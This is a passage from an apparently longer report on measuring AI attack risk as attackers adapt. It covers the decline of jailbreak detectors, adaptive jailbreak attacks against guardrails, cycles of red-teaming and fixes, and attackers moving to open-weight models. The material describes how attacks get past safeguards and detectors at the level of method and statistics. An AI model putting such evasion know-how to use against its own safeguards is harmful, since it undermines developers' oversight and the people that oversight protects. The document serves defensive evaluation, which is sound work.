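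Ordinary drift did much less damage. Filters trained on the mailing list and tested on a different collection of email did only marginally worse than filters trained on that second collection. A filter could therefore handle unfamiliar mail well and still fail completely against one attack by someone who had studied it.

When the researchers let the two sides keep taking turns, the contest never settled. In one version, the filter's performance alternated between two levels, so an evaluator who tested every second round would have got the same result each time and concluded that nothing was changing.

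### Better attackers or different attackers

The success rate of attacks can rise because attackers learn or because skilled people send a larger share of the attacks. Suppose skilled people send 10% of the attacks on the imaginary assistant and succeed 22% of the time, while everyone else succeeds 2% of the time. The overall rate is 0.1 × 22% + 0.9 × 2% = 4%, the figure used so far. If skilled people start sending 30% of the attacks, the rate rises to 8%, although no individual has improved. The rate would also be 8% if the mix stayed the same and everyone became twice as successful.

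An evaluator who sees only the category's failure rate can't tell these cases apart. Comparing each account's success rate in March with its rate in September would help, because a change in who attacks can't affect that comparison. Even then, an account that improves may have copied a method from someone else.

Defences can also interrupt the record of how attackers adapt. OpenAI says in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 that it may restrict, suspend or ban accounts that reach defined risk thresholds. These measures change who attacks without making anyone more or less skilled, and a banned attacker may come back with a new account or move to another provider.

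The spam experiment shows only learning, since a single simulated spammer sent the same messages throughout. Records of real attacks usually combine both effects.

### Malware detectors over two years

Malware researchers have used dated records to measure how fast detectors get worse. In *TESSERACT* (2018), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2016, about 10% of them malware. They trained three detectors from earlier research on the 2014 apps, then tested them separately on the apps from each month of 2015 and 2016.

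Their main monthly score was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) with recall (the share of malware that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

To summarise a series of monthly scores, they defined a measure called area under time, or AUT:

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2

Here f(k) is the score in month k, N is the number of months, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. AUT is the area under the line that joins the monthly scores, scaled so that a detector with a perfect score every month gets 1.

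For example, a detector that scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in four successive months has an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6. A detector that scores 0.6 every month has the same AUT. AUT is useful for comparing detectors over a fixed period, but someone who wants to know how long a rate lasts also needs the monthly scores.

Over the 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.64 for a deep-learning detector, 0.58 for a detector called DREBIN and 0.32 for one called MaMaDroid. By AUT for recall, they caught an average of about 53%, 48% and 20% of malware over the same period. When the researchers mixed apps from all three years in both training and testing, DREBIN's F1 was 0.91 and MaMaDroid's was 0.83. Mixing the dates puts close relatives of the same malware in both the training and test data, so the detector is tested on malware similar to what it was trained on. A developer who trains an attack classifier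 on past traffic should therefore test it only on later traffic.

Pendlebury and colleagues then retrained two of the detectors every month. In most versions, people would label only the apps that the detector was least sure about.

| Apps labelled over two years | AUT for DREBIN | AUT for MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 3,589 (5%) | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 0.80 | 0.66 |
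| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

For DREBIN, adding about one label a day recovered more than half as much as full retraining did. Labelling everything would take about 99 labels a day, more than the 80 an earlier study estimated an average company could manage. Even full retraining left DREBIN well below 0.91, because each month still brought malware that was not in the training data.

The study can't show why the detectors got worse. Malware authors may have learned, different authors may have become active, or ordinary apps may have changed. It also doesn't show that anyone was trying to beat these three detectors in particular.

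Newer data from a neighbouring field show a similar decline. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three detectors of malware-generated domain names, using data from 2017 to 2025. The share of malicious names the detectors missed rose sharply as the gap between the training year and the test year widened. Studies like these need dated attacks, but *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that most security benchmarks don't have a usable time axis.

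### Jailbreaks from 2023

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) compiles 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests to AI assistants, dated from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks are all single messages that people wrote by hand, using methods that work with many different harmful requests. The benign requests come from WildChat.

The researchers trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of benign requests. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

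R depends on the attacks that get through, and the detector missed more than 27 times as many after its detection rate fell from 99.8% to 94.5%. The imaginary assistant receives 500 attacks in every 100,000 requests. If all of them would succeed without a detector, this one would let through 1 at the start and 27.5 at the end. The final figure is fairly uncertain because it comes from a single run, and the fixed detector's results varied by about 2 percentage points when the researchers repeated the main experiment.

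Weekly retraining removed almost all of the decline. A detector retrained each week on human labels caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole test period, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one. The detector also reached 99.7% when it was retrained each week on its own labels. Retraining this way would take much less human work, since nobody has to read the requests after the first month.

It worked only when the detector started with enough human-labelled data. The next table shows the share of jailbreaks the detector caught when its starting data covered one week instead of a month, with the threshold set to flag 0.3% of benign requests.

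| Retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Weekly | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Monthly | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% |

When the detector started with one week of data and was retrained every two months, using its own labels was no better than not retraining it. Human labels worked well in every case. Retraining on only the most uncertain half of the data to save computing time also failed to improve the detector, even with a full month of starting data. At a threshold that flagged 1% of benign requests, it caught 97.8% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% without retraining.

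#### How the methods spread

About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from simulated use rather than recorded attacks. Piet and colleagues started from 76 methods on a website where visitors voted for the ones that worked, and used 188 archived copies of the site to follow the votes. They drew ten attacks for each day, half representing novices, who choose a method in proportion to its total votes, and half representing experienced users, who choose in proportion to how fast its votes are growing. Most of the other jailbreaks came from dated posts on sites such as Reddit and Discord.

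In this model, a new method can spread very quickly. Suppose an old method has 300 votes and has stopped gaining any, while a new one has 30 and gains more every day. Novices choose the new method 9% of the time and experienced users always choose it, so it accounts for about 55% of that day's attacks. Since new methods could spread this fast, the detector's slow decline suggests that they mostly resembled older ones. Piet and colleagues also conclude that jailbreaks of this kind evolved gradually.

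The votes are still weak evidence of how methods spread among real users. They record what visitors to one website recommended, not what anyone sent to an assistant. The researchers also treated the day a method had the most votes as the day it first appeared. The data therefore leave out its early use by the people who discovered it, when a detector may be least prepared.

The data show how a detector's performance changes over time as the attack methods in circulation change. They can't show a change in who attacks, because the model keeps the split between novices and experienced users at half each. They also can't show attackers learning to beat the detector, because the researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about it or didn't adapt to it.

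#### Methods unlike the old ones

Gradual change also makes self-labelling possible, but a sufficiently different method defeats it. The researchers tested the retrained detector on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the dataset. It caught 9% of one and 12% of the other, compared with 99.7% of the jailbreaks in the dataset. An evaluator who extrapolated from the previous nine months would not have predicted rates this low.

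A second system did better on these attacks. It checks whether a suspicious message makes a model answer other requests known to be harmful, so it relies on an attack's effect instead of its wording. It caught 40% and 59% of the two new kinds, and its performance on the original data stayed constant over the ten months. However, on that data it caught only 81.5% of all attempts and 95.9% of those that produced harmful output, while wrongly flagging 1% of benign requests. In the imaginary assistant's traffic, that 1% would mean about 995 false alarms for every 500 attacks. Piet and colleagues suggest using the system to flag possible new threats for human analysts.

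All this traffic is about three years old, and the attacks in it targeted the assistants of 2023. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026) still cites the study as evidence that detectors can get substantially worse as attacks change. The nine-month decline is best read as an example of how a detector can get worse over time, not as an estimate for a current assistant.

### Fixed and adaptive tests of the same defence

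A fixed test uses attack prompts that someone wrote before seeing the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defended assistant responds and revises the next attempt. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) ran both kinds of test on the same defences, using harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. The next table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

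| Defence | Fixed attack prompts | AutoDAN-Turbo (adaptive) | X-Teaming (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.2% | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 9.6% | 93.4% | 35.2% |
| GuardAgent | 18.2% | 87.8% | 47.4% |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 3.1% | 17.8% | 7.8% |

Llama Guard 3 is a classifier that screens requests, SafeHarbor looks up safety rules in a memory of risks, and GuardAgent uses a second model to check each proposed action. Self-Evolving Defense, the researchers' own method, turns each successful attack into a written rule and adds the relevant rules to the model's instructions for later requests.

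The rise in attack success from 8.2% to 97.9% against Llama Guard 3 exaggerates what the attacker gained by adapting, because AutoDAN-Turbo is a stronger attack that succeeds 98% of the time even with no defence. A fairer measure is the fraction of successful attacks that each defence removed. Llama Guard 3 removed 68% with fixed prompts, but only 20% with X-Teaming and almost none with AutoDAN-Turbo. SafeHarbor removed 62%, 30% and 5% respectively. Self-Evolving Defense removed 88%, 84% and 82%, so its result with fixed prompts was a reasonable guide to its results against adaptive attacks.

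The gap between defences was smaller on other models. On Kimi K3, X-Teaming succeeded 28.1% of the time with no defence, 13.9% with SafeHarbor and 10.5% with Self-Evolving Defense. The researchers left Kimi K3 and a third model, GLM-5.2, out of the fixed comparison because fixed attacks already had near-zero success rates against them. Yet the adaptive attacks succeeded between 16% and 30% of the time on these two models without a defence.

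Le and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues as further evidence that attackers who keep adjusting their attempts can get past fixed defences.

#### How many attempts a defence adds

The adaptive tests measure how long a defence lasts by counting attempts instead of months. In a run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 with no defence, and its successful attacks took a median of 3 rounds. It succeeded on all 100 with Llama Guard 3 and on 93 with SafeHarbor, with a median of 4 rounds in both cases. With Self-Evolving Defense it succeeded on 10, with a median of 11.5 rounds.

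These success rates can't go straight into the formula for R because they count harmful requests on which the attacker eventually succeeded, while the formula counts responses. The average success took 5.7 rounds with Llama Guard 3 and 4.1 without it. If each round produces one response, the success rate per response fell from a little under one in four to about one in six, even though the attacker eventually succeeded on every request.

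The extra rounds also increase the weight on attacks. An attacker who needs 5.7 rounds instead of 4.1 sends about 39% more attack messages, each about 28% less likely to succeed, so the number of failures stays about the same. A developer who updated the success rate but kept the old weight would wrongly record an improvement.

#### Freezing a defence that learns

Le and colleagues also tested what happens when their defence stops learning. They ran X-Teaming against GLM-5.2 and froze one copy of the defence after the first 100 harmful requests. Over the whole run, the attack succeeded on 23.4% of requests with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen copy and 9.4% with the copy that kept learning. Most of the benefit came from rules written early on, but continued learning reduced the success rate by nearly a third compared with the frozen copy.

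The learning defence can write a rule against an attack only after that attack has succeeded, and the researchers warn that it may do worse against attacks very different from earlier ones. When the defence kept learning during a test of harmless tasks, it wrote rules that blocked some of them.

All of these tests used the same attacking programs throughout, so they show how those programs learn but not how the mix of attackers changes. They also don't show how many real attackers would make 11 attempts before giving up.

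### How fast defenders respond

Developers now search for new attacks continuously. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours in an automated search for widely reusable jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 before release, and planned to continue the search while the model was in use. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, changes the safeguards and tests the same attack again.

The strongest jailbreak from the automated search shows one such cycle. With blocking turned off, an attacker using it completed 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test, almost the same as the model's normal score of 83.6%. With the safeguards of the time, the attacker completed 10.0%, and after further changes to the safeguards, none. A modified version of this jailbreak, or a different one, might still succeed.

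The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found widely reusable cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific ones it received, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. The institute's testers could read the exact policy wording and the monitoring model's reasoning, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Ordinary attackers lack these advantages, so they would probably need longer, even with the same skill.

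OpenAI's account gives the order of the steps but not the time from a report to a fix. Four private testing organisations got access on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. If the launch was on 9 July, the day OpenAI published the system card, no fix for those findings took longer than 36 days. Many were probably much faster, since the company made changes throughout the testing.

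The time to a fix matters because it determines how long an attack keeps working. Suppose attackers need *s* days to find a working method after each fix, and the developer needs *f* days to find and block it. A method then works for this share of the time:

share of time exposed = f/(s + f)

If attackers need one day to find a working method and the developer needs seven to fix it, the assistant is exposed 88% of the time. Cutting the fix time to one day reduces that to 50%. If the developer also makes attacks harder, so that attackers need nine days, it falls to 10%. A test run immediately after a fix covers only the periods when no method works, so it will underestimate exposure in an average month.

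Old attacks can also start working again when the developer changes the model or its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company retests all the jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds to make sure its defences still cover them. It also describes a round-the-clock rapid-response programme and work with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

A new model makes the previous defence rate obsolete even if attackers do not adapt. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures cover the models' own refusals, without the product's classifiers, and were measured before the public could study Astra. The developer therefore needs to measure the rate again at launch and once more after attackers have had time to work on the model.

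## Reporting attack risk when attackers respond to the defence

The weights on different attack methods depend on the safeguards, because attackers prefer methods that work. When a developer blocks a common method, fewer of those attacks succeed, and many of the people who used it may try another. The weight on recipe requests doesn't depend on how well the assistant blocks jailbreaks, so an evaluator can measure it before the safeguards change and still use it afterwards.

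### A fix that makes the total worse

In a second imaginary assistant's traffic, attacks make up 0.2% of requests, or 200 in every 100,000. Attackers use two methods. Method A accounts for 80% of attacks and succeeds 10% of the time, and method B accounts for 20% and succeeds 20% of the time. The developer then finds a fix that cuts method A's success rate to 1%.

| | Method A | Method B | Successes per 100,000 requests |
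|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 160 attacks, 10% succeed | 40 attacks, 20% succeed | 24 |
| After the fix, with the old weights | 160 attacks, 1% succeed | 40 attacks, 20% succeed | 9.6 |
| After attackers move to B | 20 attacks, 1% succeed | 180 attacks, 20% succeed | 36.2 |

An evaluator who retests both methods but keeps the old weights will report that the fix removed 60% of successful attacks. If attackers switch methods until 90% of attacks use method B, the true figure for successful attacks is 36.2, about 50% higher than before the fix.

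The rise of 12.2 is the sum of −14.4 from rate drift (the lower success rate), +14 from mix drift (the change in methods) and +12.6 from their interaction. An evaluator who uses the old weights measures only the −14.4.

If *b* is method B's share of attacks, the total after the fix is 2 + 38*b*. The fix lowers the total as long as *b* stays below about 58%. For the fix to raise the total, more than about 47% of method A's attacks would have to switch to method B.

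### When attackers switch

The usual explanation for why most attackers began with the less successful method is cost. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) makes cost central to its model, a game between two players called Jury and Contestant. Jury first publishes a classifier. Contestant, who knows the classifier, can then change an input before submitting it, at a cost. Contestant gets 1 for an accepted input and −1 for a rejected one, so changing an input that would otherwise be rejected is worthwhile only if the change costs less than 2.

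The same reasoning works with success rates. Let V be what a successful attack is worth to an attacker. Before the fix, method B offers an extra 0.10V per attempt, so attackers stay with method A if the extra time, skill or money B requires is worth more than that to them. After the fix, the advantage is 0.19V. If a success is worth $100, attackers switch if they value the extra time, skill or money at between $10 and $19 per attempt. Those who value it at more keep using method A or give up.

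The developer rarely knows how these costs are distributed, but a rough estimate can be enough to design a better defence. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function meant to approximate the revenue spammers lose by changing a message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers made only small changes and the cost estimates were substantially wrong. They also proved that finding a nearly optimal classifier is computationally intractable for some cost functions.

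Hardt and colleagues assume that Contestant knows the classifier exactly. Attackers on a real assistant usually don't, and *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies the case where they have to estimate it from examples. This takes time, so most attackers may still be using method A in the first days after the fix. An evaluator who measured then would correctly find a rate near 9.6, but the same measurement a month later could give 36.2.

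### When re-estimating the weights settles down

A developer can measure the weights again after each fix, adjust the defence and repeat. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this process settles. Their framework covers any model whose use changes the data it later receives, and includes strategic classification as a special case. In this framework, D(θ) is the traffic that arrives when the developer uses defence θ. L(θ, D) is the average loss of defence θ on traffic D, where the loss might be the number of successful attacks. A defence can then be good in two ways.

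A defence θ_S is performatively stable if no other defence would do better on the traffic that θ_S attracts:

L(θ_S, D(θ_S)) ≤ L(θ, D(θ_S)) for every θ

A defence θ_O is performatively optimal if no other defence would do better on the traffic that the other defence would attract:

L(θ_O, D(θ_O)) ≤ L(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

At a stable point, a developer who re-estimates everything from the latest traffic ends up with the same defence again. The latest data give no reason to change it, but many attacks may still succeed.

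Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated re-estimation reaches a unique stable point if

ε·β/γ < 1

Here ε is the most that traffic can shift for each unit of change in the defence, β limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. Convergence therefore requires attackers to respond weakly enough. The proof also requires the loss to be curved everywhere. If the loss is linear, re-estimation can fail to converge however weakly attackers respond.

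In the simplest case β and γ are equal, so only ε matters. A developer might divide a review team's time between the two methods each month in proportion to last month's attacks. If a share *x* of the time goes to method B, method B's share of the next month's attacks is 0.5 − ε(*x* − 0.5), because attackers avoid whichever method gets more review time. If *x* starts at 90% and ε is 0.5, method B's share of attacks goes to 30%, 60%, 45% and 52.5%, and eventually settles at 50%. If ε is 1, it alternates between 10% and 90% indefinitely.

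A better procedure won't always help. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) showed that once ε·β/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The stable point is easy to find with two methods of attack, where it is 50%, but the difficulty arises when the defence has many settings.

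### When it cycles

Sometimes no stable point exists. Suppose the second imaginary assistant has a strict filter that cuts an attack method's success rate to 1%. The filter blocks so many ordinary requests that the developer can apply it to only one method at a time. Attackers always switch until 90% of attacks use the unfiltered method.

With the filter on method A, 36.2 attacks succeed per 100,000 requests. Nearly all use method B, so the forecast based on last month's traffic is that moving the filter to B would cut the total to 3.8. When the developer moves it, attackers return to A and the actual figure is 18.2. The forecast based on the new traffic is that moving the filter back to A would give 5.8, but when the developer does so, the figure is 36.2 again. Each forecast is too low by a factor of about five or six, although its weights are never more than a month old. Perdomo and colleagues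 give an equally simple example in which the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

The developer would do best to leave the filter on method B and accept 18.2 every month. This choice is performatively optimal but not stable, because another choice would look better on each month's data.

Replaying old attacks against a different defence gives the same false impression. Over a full cycle, an average of 27.2 attacks succeed per 100,000 requests. Replaying the logged attacks with the filter always on B gives an average of 11, but attackers would have sent different attacks if the filter had stayed there. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) uses a measure called Stackelberg regret, which compares the learner's results with those the best fixed classifier would have had once people responded to it. Here, the best fixed setting would have averaged 18.2, so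 moving the filter led to 9 more successful attacks per 100,000 requests, whereas the replay suggests 16.2 more.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that even when there is no single stable point, a developer can choose at random among several versions of a model, and a suitable mixture will be stable however people respond. The versions must come from an updating rule that does nearly as well, in hindsight, as the best fixed setting. No rule can do that with the all-or-nothing filter, because attackers respond to each change to it.

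Gradual adjustment can do as well as any fixed split if the developer can divide the filter between attack methods. Suppose an even split cuts method A's success rate to 5.5% and method B's to 10.5%, and attackers switch methods whenever the split passes halfway. Each day the developer shifts the filter slightly in the direction that would have reduced successes the day before, and shifts it further when the reduction would have been larger. The split then stays close to even. On about 72% of days most attacks use A, and on the rest most use B. Attacks succeed about 14 times per 100,000 requests on average, and no fixed split would have had a lower average on that traffic.

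Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same defence always attracts the same traffic, but attackers who have had a year to practise may respond differently to a filter they have encountered before. Farina and Perdomo extend the earlier result to traffic that depends on the whole history of deployed models. An evaluator still can't calculate next month's attack weights from either result, because neither predicts how attackers will respond.

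How often the developer changes the defence also matters. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) notes that a developer who never updates a model causes no further shifts but can't reach a stable point, while one who updates too eagerly may cause shifts large enough to slow convergence. Frequent updates also mean that each sample used to measure attack weights mixes attackers who have responded to the latest change with those who haven't. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a way to find stable mixtures with few deployments, which would leave more time to collect data on each deployment.

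### Attackers who leave for another provider

Attackers can also leave the provider. This is a form of displacement, in which attackers move from a blocked method, account or provider to another. Suppose that after the fix to method A, 120 of its 160 attacks per 100,000 requests move to an open-weight model, which people can run on their own computers without a company monitoring them. The remaining 40 attacks with method A produce 0.4 successes, and method B still produces 8. Attacks fall from 0.2% of the provider's traffic to 0.08%, and successes fall from 24 to 8.4.

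Those figures are correct for the provider's own product. If 60% of the attacks that moved to the open-weight model succeed, they add 72 successes, and the combined total is 80.4. The total harm may still have fallen. If the open-weight model is weak enough that each success there does a tenth as much damage, those 72 count as 7.2, and the combined total is 15.6, compared with 24 before the fix.

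Attackers have alternatives to monitored assistants. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. NCSC officials described attackers combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that the safeguards on older open models were easy to overcome. The NCSC's account shows what these attackers were using in November, but not whether they had previously used a monitored assistant, so it can't be used to estimate the share of attackers that a fix would drive away.

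That share probably depends on how good the alternatives are. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open-weight models are approaching the cyber capabilities of the leading companies' models, and that underground marketplaces sell jailbroken models. An article in Lawfare cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model released in January 2026, which found that the model was competitive with the leading American models of the time on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An attacker who needed those skills had a reason to stay with a monitored service and look for another jailbreak. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC expects most groups outside the most capable to use or repurpose both commercial and open-source models.

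The attackers who leave may be more skilled than those who stay. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarising Anthropic's reports on misuse, warns that Anthropic can observe only its own models and that more sophisticated attackers may go elsewhere to avoid monitoring. In the earlier example, skilled people send 10% of attacks but account for 55% of successes. If they all leave, successes fall by 55% and attacks by only 10%, even though the safeguards have not improved.

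Some displaced attackers remain in the same company's traffic. A banned attacker who buys resold access appears under someone else's account, which may carry many people's requests. OpenAI lets businesses that use its API attach an identifier for each end user, which helps it trace misuse to individuals, but an illegal reseller has little reason to supply accurate ones. OpenAI also lets ChatGPT and Codex users retry prompts on less capable models, to reduce the inconvenience of GPT-5.6 Sol's strict safeguards for legitimate users. Attackers can presumably do the same, and an evaluator who looked only at Sol's traffic would count those who switched as gone.

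The attack share can also fall because ordinary traffic has grown or because the classifier misses a new method. The evaluator therefore still needs human labels on unflagged conversations and raw counts across all of a company's models. Providers could detect some movement between their services by pooling counts, but nobody counts requests to models that people run privately.

### What a later measurement still shows

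A rate measured after attackers have responded still accurately describes harm in that period. If an evaluator grades a uniform sample of October's responses and finds 36.2 successful attacks per 100,000 requests, then people received harmful responses at roughly that rate, whatever made attackers choose method B. The developer can use the figure to decide whether October's harm was tolerable, and an outside body can use it to check whether the developer kept to a promised limit. But October's weights can mislead when used to forecast what a new defence will do in November.

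A forecast that uses old weights may still be good enough if few attackers switch methods. For example, if only a tenth of method A's attacks move to method B, the true figure after the fix is 12.6, about 1.3 times the forecast of 9.6.

Some evidence suggests that many attackers keep using methods they know. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", although the attackers' software changed. The agency named six hacking frameworks and said that "different tools come and go". But nobody had repaired these weaknesses in victims' computer systems, so attackers had no reason to look for others. The slow decline of the jailbreak detector trained on 2023 data is more relevant here because it concerns attacks on assistants, but that dataset rests on the assumption that attackers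 did not adapt to the detector. Neither source shows what attackers do after a defence blocks the method they rely on.

### Reporting attacks apart from ordinary traffic

Attack weights can change much faster than the others, so the developer can report attacks separately. The first imaginary assistant, with its total of 39.7 failures per 100,000 responses, would have two figures: about 19.8 failures per 100,000 ordinary requests, including sensitive ones, and 4,000 per 100,000 attempted attacks. The figure for ordinary requests could stay usable for months, even if the attack figure went out of date in a week. The developer should also publish the number of attacks so that readers can calculate the total.

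To separate attacks from ordinary requests, the evaluator needs a classifier, and its mistakes distort the measured failure rate. The classifier in the earlier example flags about two ordinary requests for every real attack. Because ordinary requests hardly ever produce a failure, the failure rate for the flagged group is about 1.3%, a third of the true 4% for attacks. People therefore have to label enough flagged conversations to remove the ordinary ones from the calculation.

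OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card partly separates attack risk from ordinary use, with jailbreak test results in one section and forecasts for ordinary use in another. However, the forecasts come from a uniform sample of eligible conversations, which presumably includes some attempted attacks, so the forecast rates are not for ordinary requests alone.

Separate reporting doesn't account for attackers switching methods. In the example with methods A and B, the attack line would still fall from 24 to 9.6 if the evaluator used the old weights.

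### Success at a stated level of effort

An evaluator can avoid weighting the methods by asking how often an attacker succeeds with a given amount of effort. The attacker may use any method, so there is no need to know how many people currently use each one. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

s(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

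| Attempts | Method A after the fix | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% |
| 100 | 63% | almost 100% |

An attacker who always chooses the better method succeeds on the first attempt 20% of the time both before and after the fix to method A. This measure correctly shows no benefit against attackers who can use either method, but it leaves out the benefit of stopping people who know only method A.

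The formula is only a starting point because real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, while account bans can end the series early. An evaluator therefore has to run the attempts and state the full budget: the number of attempts, the hours or money spent, what the attacker can observe, and whether a blocked attacker may start again. According to Johnson, Loui told a conference in November 2026 that attackers using older models could simply open a new session and try again.

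OpenAI's jailbreak test follows this approach. Its attackers probe, adapt and escalate over several turns, and the company reports the worst-case share of attacks that the model withstands at different attacker budgets. OpenAI warns that results vary more at high budgets, where both the model and the grader must handle every jailbreak scenario. The test leaves out many of the live product's safeguards, so its results apply to the model's own resistance. In August 2026, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that controls only one message per attempt, and reported the average success rate per attempt. That average is closer to the quantity used in the formula for R, but it is a poor guide to the risk from someone who keeps trying.

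The measured risk depends on the choice of attacker as much as on the query budget. Le and colleagues used two adaptive attack programs, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, each with a fixed number of queries per harmful request. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GuardAgent held up better than SafeHarbor against AutoDAN-Turbo but worse against X-Teaming. An evaluator who used only one of these programs could have recommended the wrong defence.

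A success rate at a stated level of effort also doesn't show how many people attack or how much effort they are willing to make. Readers would need both to convert it into harmful responses per day, so it supplements the traffic-weighted rate rather than replaces it.

### Time until someone gets past the defence

Developers can also report how long skilled testers take to defeat a defence. In the formula for the share of time an assistant is exposed, this is *s*, the time attackers need to find a working method after a fix.

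The calculation has to include testers who fail. Suppose five teams have 40 hours each. Three succeed, after 4, 10 and 26 hours, and two run out of time. The successful teams took an average of about 13 hours, but that figure leaves out the 80 hours the other two spent. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, dividing the total time by the number of successes gives a better estimate of the average time to success, 120/3 = 40 hours. Half of all teams would then succeed within about 28 hours. With only three successes, both estimates are very rough.

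The evaluator must also decide what counts as getting past the defence. OpenAI focuses on universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests, because it expects serious misuse in cybersecurity to take dozens or hundreds of turns. If an attacker needs a new jailbreak for every turn, the attack takes much more effort and the model does the task less well. Measuring only the time to the first harmful answer could therefore make a defence appear to fail within minutes, even if nobody could use the model to complete a dangerous task.

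Reports of how long testers took to find a jailbreak should also state what access the testers had. The UK AI Security Institute often needed only hours to find jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, but it had information about the safeguards that ordinary attackers lack. Even with these details, the time doesn't measure how many people will use a method once somebody finds it, or how much harm they will do before the developer responds.

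### A range of attacker responses

A developer forecasting successful attacks per 100,000 requests can calculate the total for several possible attacker responses instead of choosing one set of weights. Suppose the developer has time to fix only one of the two attack methods before a release, and either fix would cut that method's success rate to 1%.

| Response of attackers using the blocked method | Successes if the developer fixes A | Successes if the developer fixes B |
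|---|---|---|
| Half give up | 8.8 | 16.2 |
| Nobody changes | 9.6 | 16.4 |
| Half switch to the other method | 24.8 | 18.2 |
| All switch to the other method | 40 | 20 |

With the old weights, fixing method A looks much better. But if more than about a quarter of the affected attackers switch, fixing method B leaves fewer successful attacks. The range from 8.8 to 40 for method A also shows that the forecast depends heavily on what attackers do, which the single figure of 9.6 does not show.

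The evaluator needs a current success rate for every known method, including those that hardly anyone uses yet. In the example, method B's 20% success rate determines the upper end of the range, although B accounts for only a fifth of attacks at first. A test set built in proportion to current attacks would contain few examples of B, so the estimate of its success rate would be uncertain.

The range can also be too narrow. If attackers find an untested method C that works half the time, 200 attacks would produce 100 successes. Attackers may also send more requests when more of their attempts fail, so the evaluator should vary the number of attacks as well as the shares.

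Records of earlier fixes can help rule out less plausible responses. For a month after each fix, the developer can follow the accounts that had used the blocked method and count how many switch, persist or stop. If between 20% and 50% of their attacks switched to other methods after previous fixes, the forecast for fixing method A narrows to between 15.7 and 24.8. Accounts that stop are harder to interpret, because their owners may have given up, opened new accounts or moved to another provider.

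## Choosing between a frozen, reweighted or rolling test set

A frozen test set, whose items and proportions never change, gives the same model the same result in March and September, apart from chance, even if users' requests have changed in between. Reweighting its items to match current traffic corrects part of the resulting error. A rolling sample, which the evaluator redraws from recent traffic at each use, corrects nearly all of it, but results from different samples are hard to compare.

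Suppose sensitive personal requests to the first imaginary assistant have doubled to 5% of traffic and attacks have become twice as successful, so the true rate has risen from 39.7 to 69.45 failures per 100,000 responses. Four test designs would give these results:

| Test design | Result | Mix drift | Rate drift | Uncovered categories | Comparing models tested months apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
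| Frozen items and weights | 39.7 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Yes |
| Frozen items, new weights | 49.45 | Caught | Missed | Missed | Yes, if every model gets the same weights |
| Rolling sample | About 69.45 | Caught | Caught | Caught once they appear in traffic | Only after rerunning one of the models |
| Frozen core beside a rolling sample | 39.7 and about 69.45 | Caught | Caught | Caught once they appear in traffic | Yes, on the core |

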